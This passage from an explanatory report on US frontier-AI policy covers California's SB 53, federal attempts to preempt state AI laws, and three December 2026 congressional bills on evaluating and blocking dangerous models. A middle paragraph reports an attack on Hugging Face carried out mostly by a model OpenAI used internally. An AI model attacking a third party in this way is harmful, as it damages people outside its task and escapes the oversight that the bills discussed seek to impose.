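Cal OES can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting, even if that standard does not require developers to report to California. It would have to withdraw approval if the federal standard later became too weak. This clause has had little practical effect so far, because Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents.

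### Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Congress first came close to blocking state AI laws before SB 53 passed. GovTech reported that in June 2025, when Newsom's working group published its final report, federal lawmakers were considering a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package. The House version would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Wiener added transparency rules to SB 53 a week later.

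Trump then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, he signed an order that directed the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. Newsom's office responded with *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Governor of California, 2025), which lists the state's rules on frontier models among the laws at risk.

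Trump's order has a limit similar to Newsom's. A president can direct federal agencies but cannot cancel a state law. To override SB 53, the administration would need an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress had authorized, or a court ruling that SB 53 was unconstitutional.

The most likely constitutional argument against SB 53 is that California is regulating a national market, as Perault and Ramaswamy contend. This argument would be hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information and keep their own promises, which is less intrusive than telling them how to make a product. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the federal government had sued California over SB 53 or that a court had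 blocked any part of it.

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from creating or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53 is such a law, so the draft would probably have suspended most of it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

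In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft with stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and a clause overriding state AI laws. A state might reasonably have considered giving up its own AI laws in exchange for these rules, since SB 53 contains neither a duty of care nor a power to block a model.

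None of these proposals became law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. No federal attempt to override SB 53 has succeeded so far, mainly because Congress has not agreed on a bill.

### The three proposals of December 2026

By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table shows how they differ.

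| Subject | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before any advanced model's release | Government safety standards, and power to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

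The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the text followed about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to prohibit fully automated AI research.

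These differences would have mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. A model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the attack, so a requirement for approval before release, like the MONITOR Act's, would not by itself have applied to it. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. Hugging Face would also seem to have had a strong claim for damages, which SB 53 does not give it.

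The SAFE AI Act's main disadvantage is its timetable. The commerce secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects a national law with mandatory safety standards in early 2027. Passage by then is far from certain. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its two-year term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Only one Republican supports any of the three bills, and Obernolte has not joined the revised version of the one he once led.

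Anthropic had also been circulating its own draft federal bill to lawmakers, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of a single national rule point out that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte and his cosponsors wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of state regulations and give developers "clear rules of the road". No state can match the federal government's experts on nuclear and biological weapons, its classified intelligence about who might try to steal a model, or its ability to negotiate with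 other countries. Cal OES, by contrast, was still writing its procedures for serious incidents seven months after SB 53 took effect.

The complaint that state laws create a patchwork was weak while those laws were so similar, but it has become stronger. Illinois now requires audits that California does not, and California may soon add its own safety standards and a moratorium on self-improving AI. A developer can comply with several reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one, but it would have more trouble if two states set incompatible safety tests. If one state imposed a moratorium, developers might move the research to another.

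The best argument for state action is that the alternative in 2025 and 2026 was no binding law. If the Senate had kept the moratorium, SB 53's transparency rules and the provisions New York and Illinois took from them would have been unenforceable, and Congress has passed nothing to replace them. States can also test an idea before the whole country adopts it. Singer and colleagues expect California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy, and legislators elsewhere have already seen from the Hugging Face case what happens when a reporting rule depends on an injury.

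These arguments are compatible with both federal and state law. In a letter to the Senate's leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Encode and other groups asked Congress to set binding safety standards and require independent audits while leaving states free to go further. Federal law would then set a minimum. Companies would still face some differences between states, but they could no longer get rid of stronger state laws by supporting a weak federal one.

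A federal floor would suit disclosure rules and audits particularly well, because a company can usually exceed one state's requirements without breaking another state's law. It would suit emergency shutdowns less well. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model that hospitals in Texas were using, people outside California would bear some of the consequences of a decision by officials they had not elected. There is a good case for giving the shutdown power to the federal government, provided that Congress creates the federal power before taking the states' power away.
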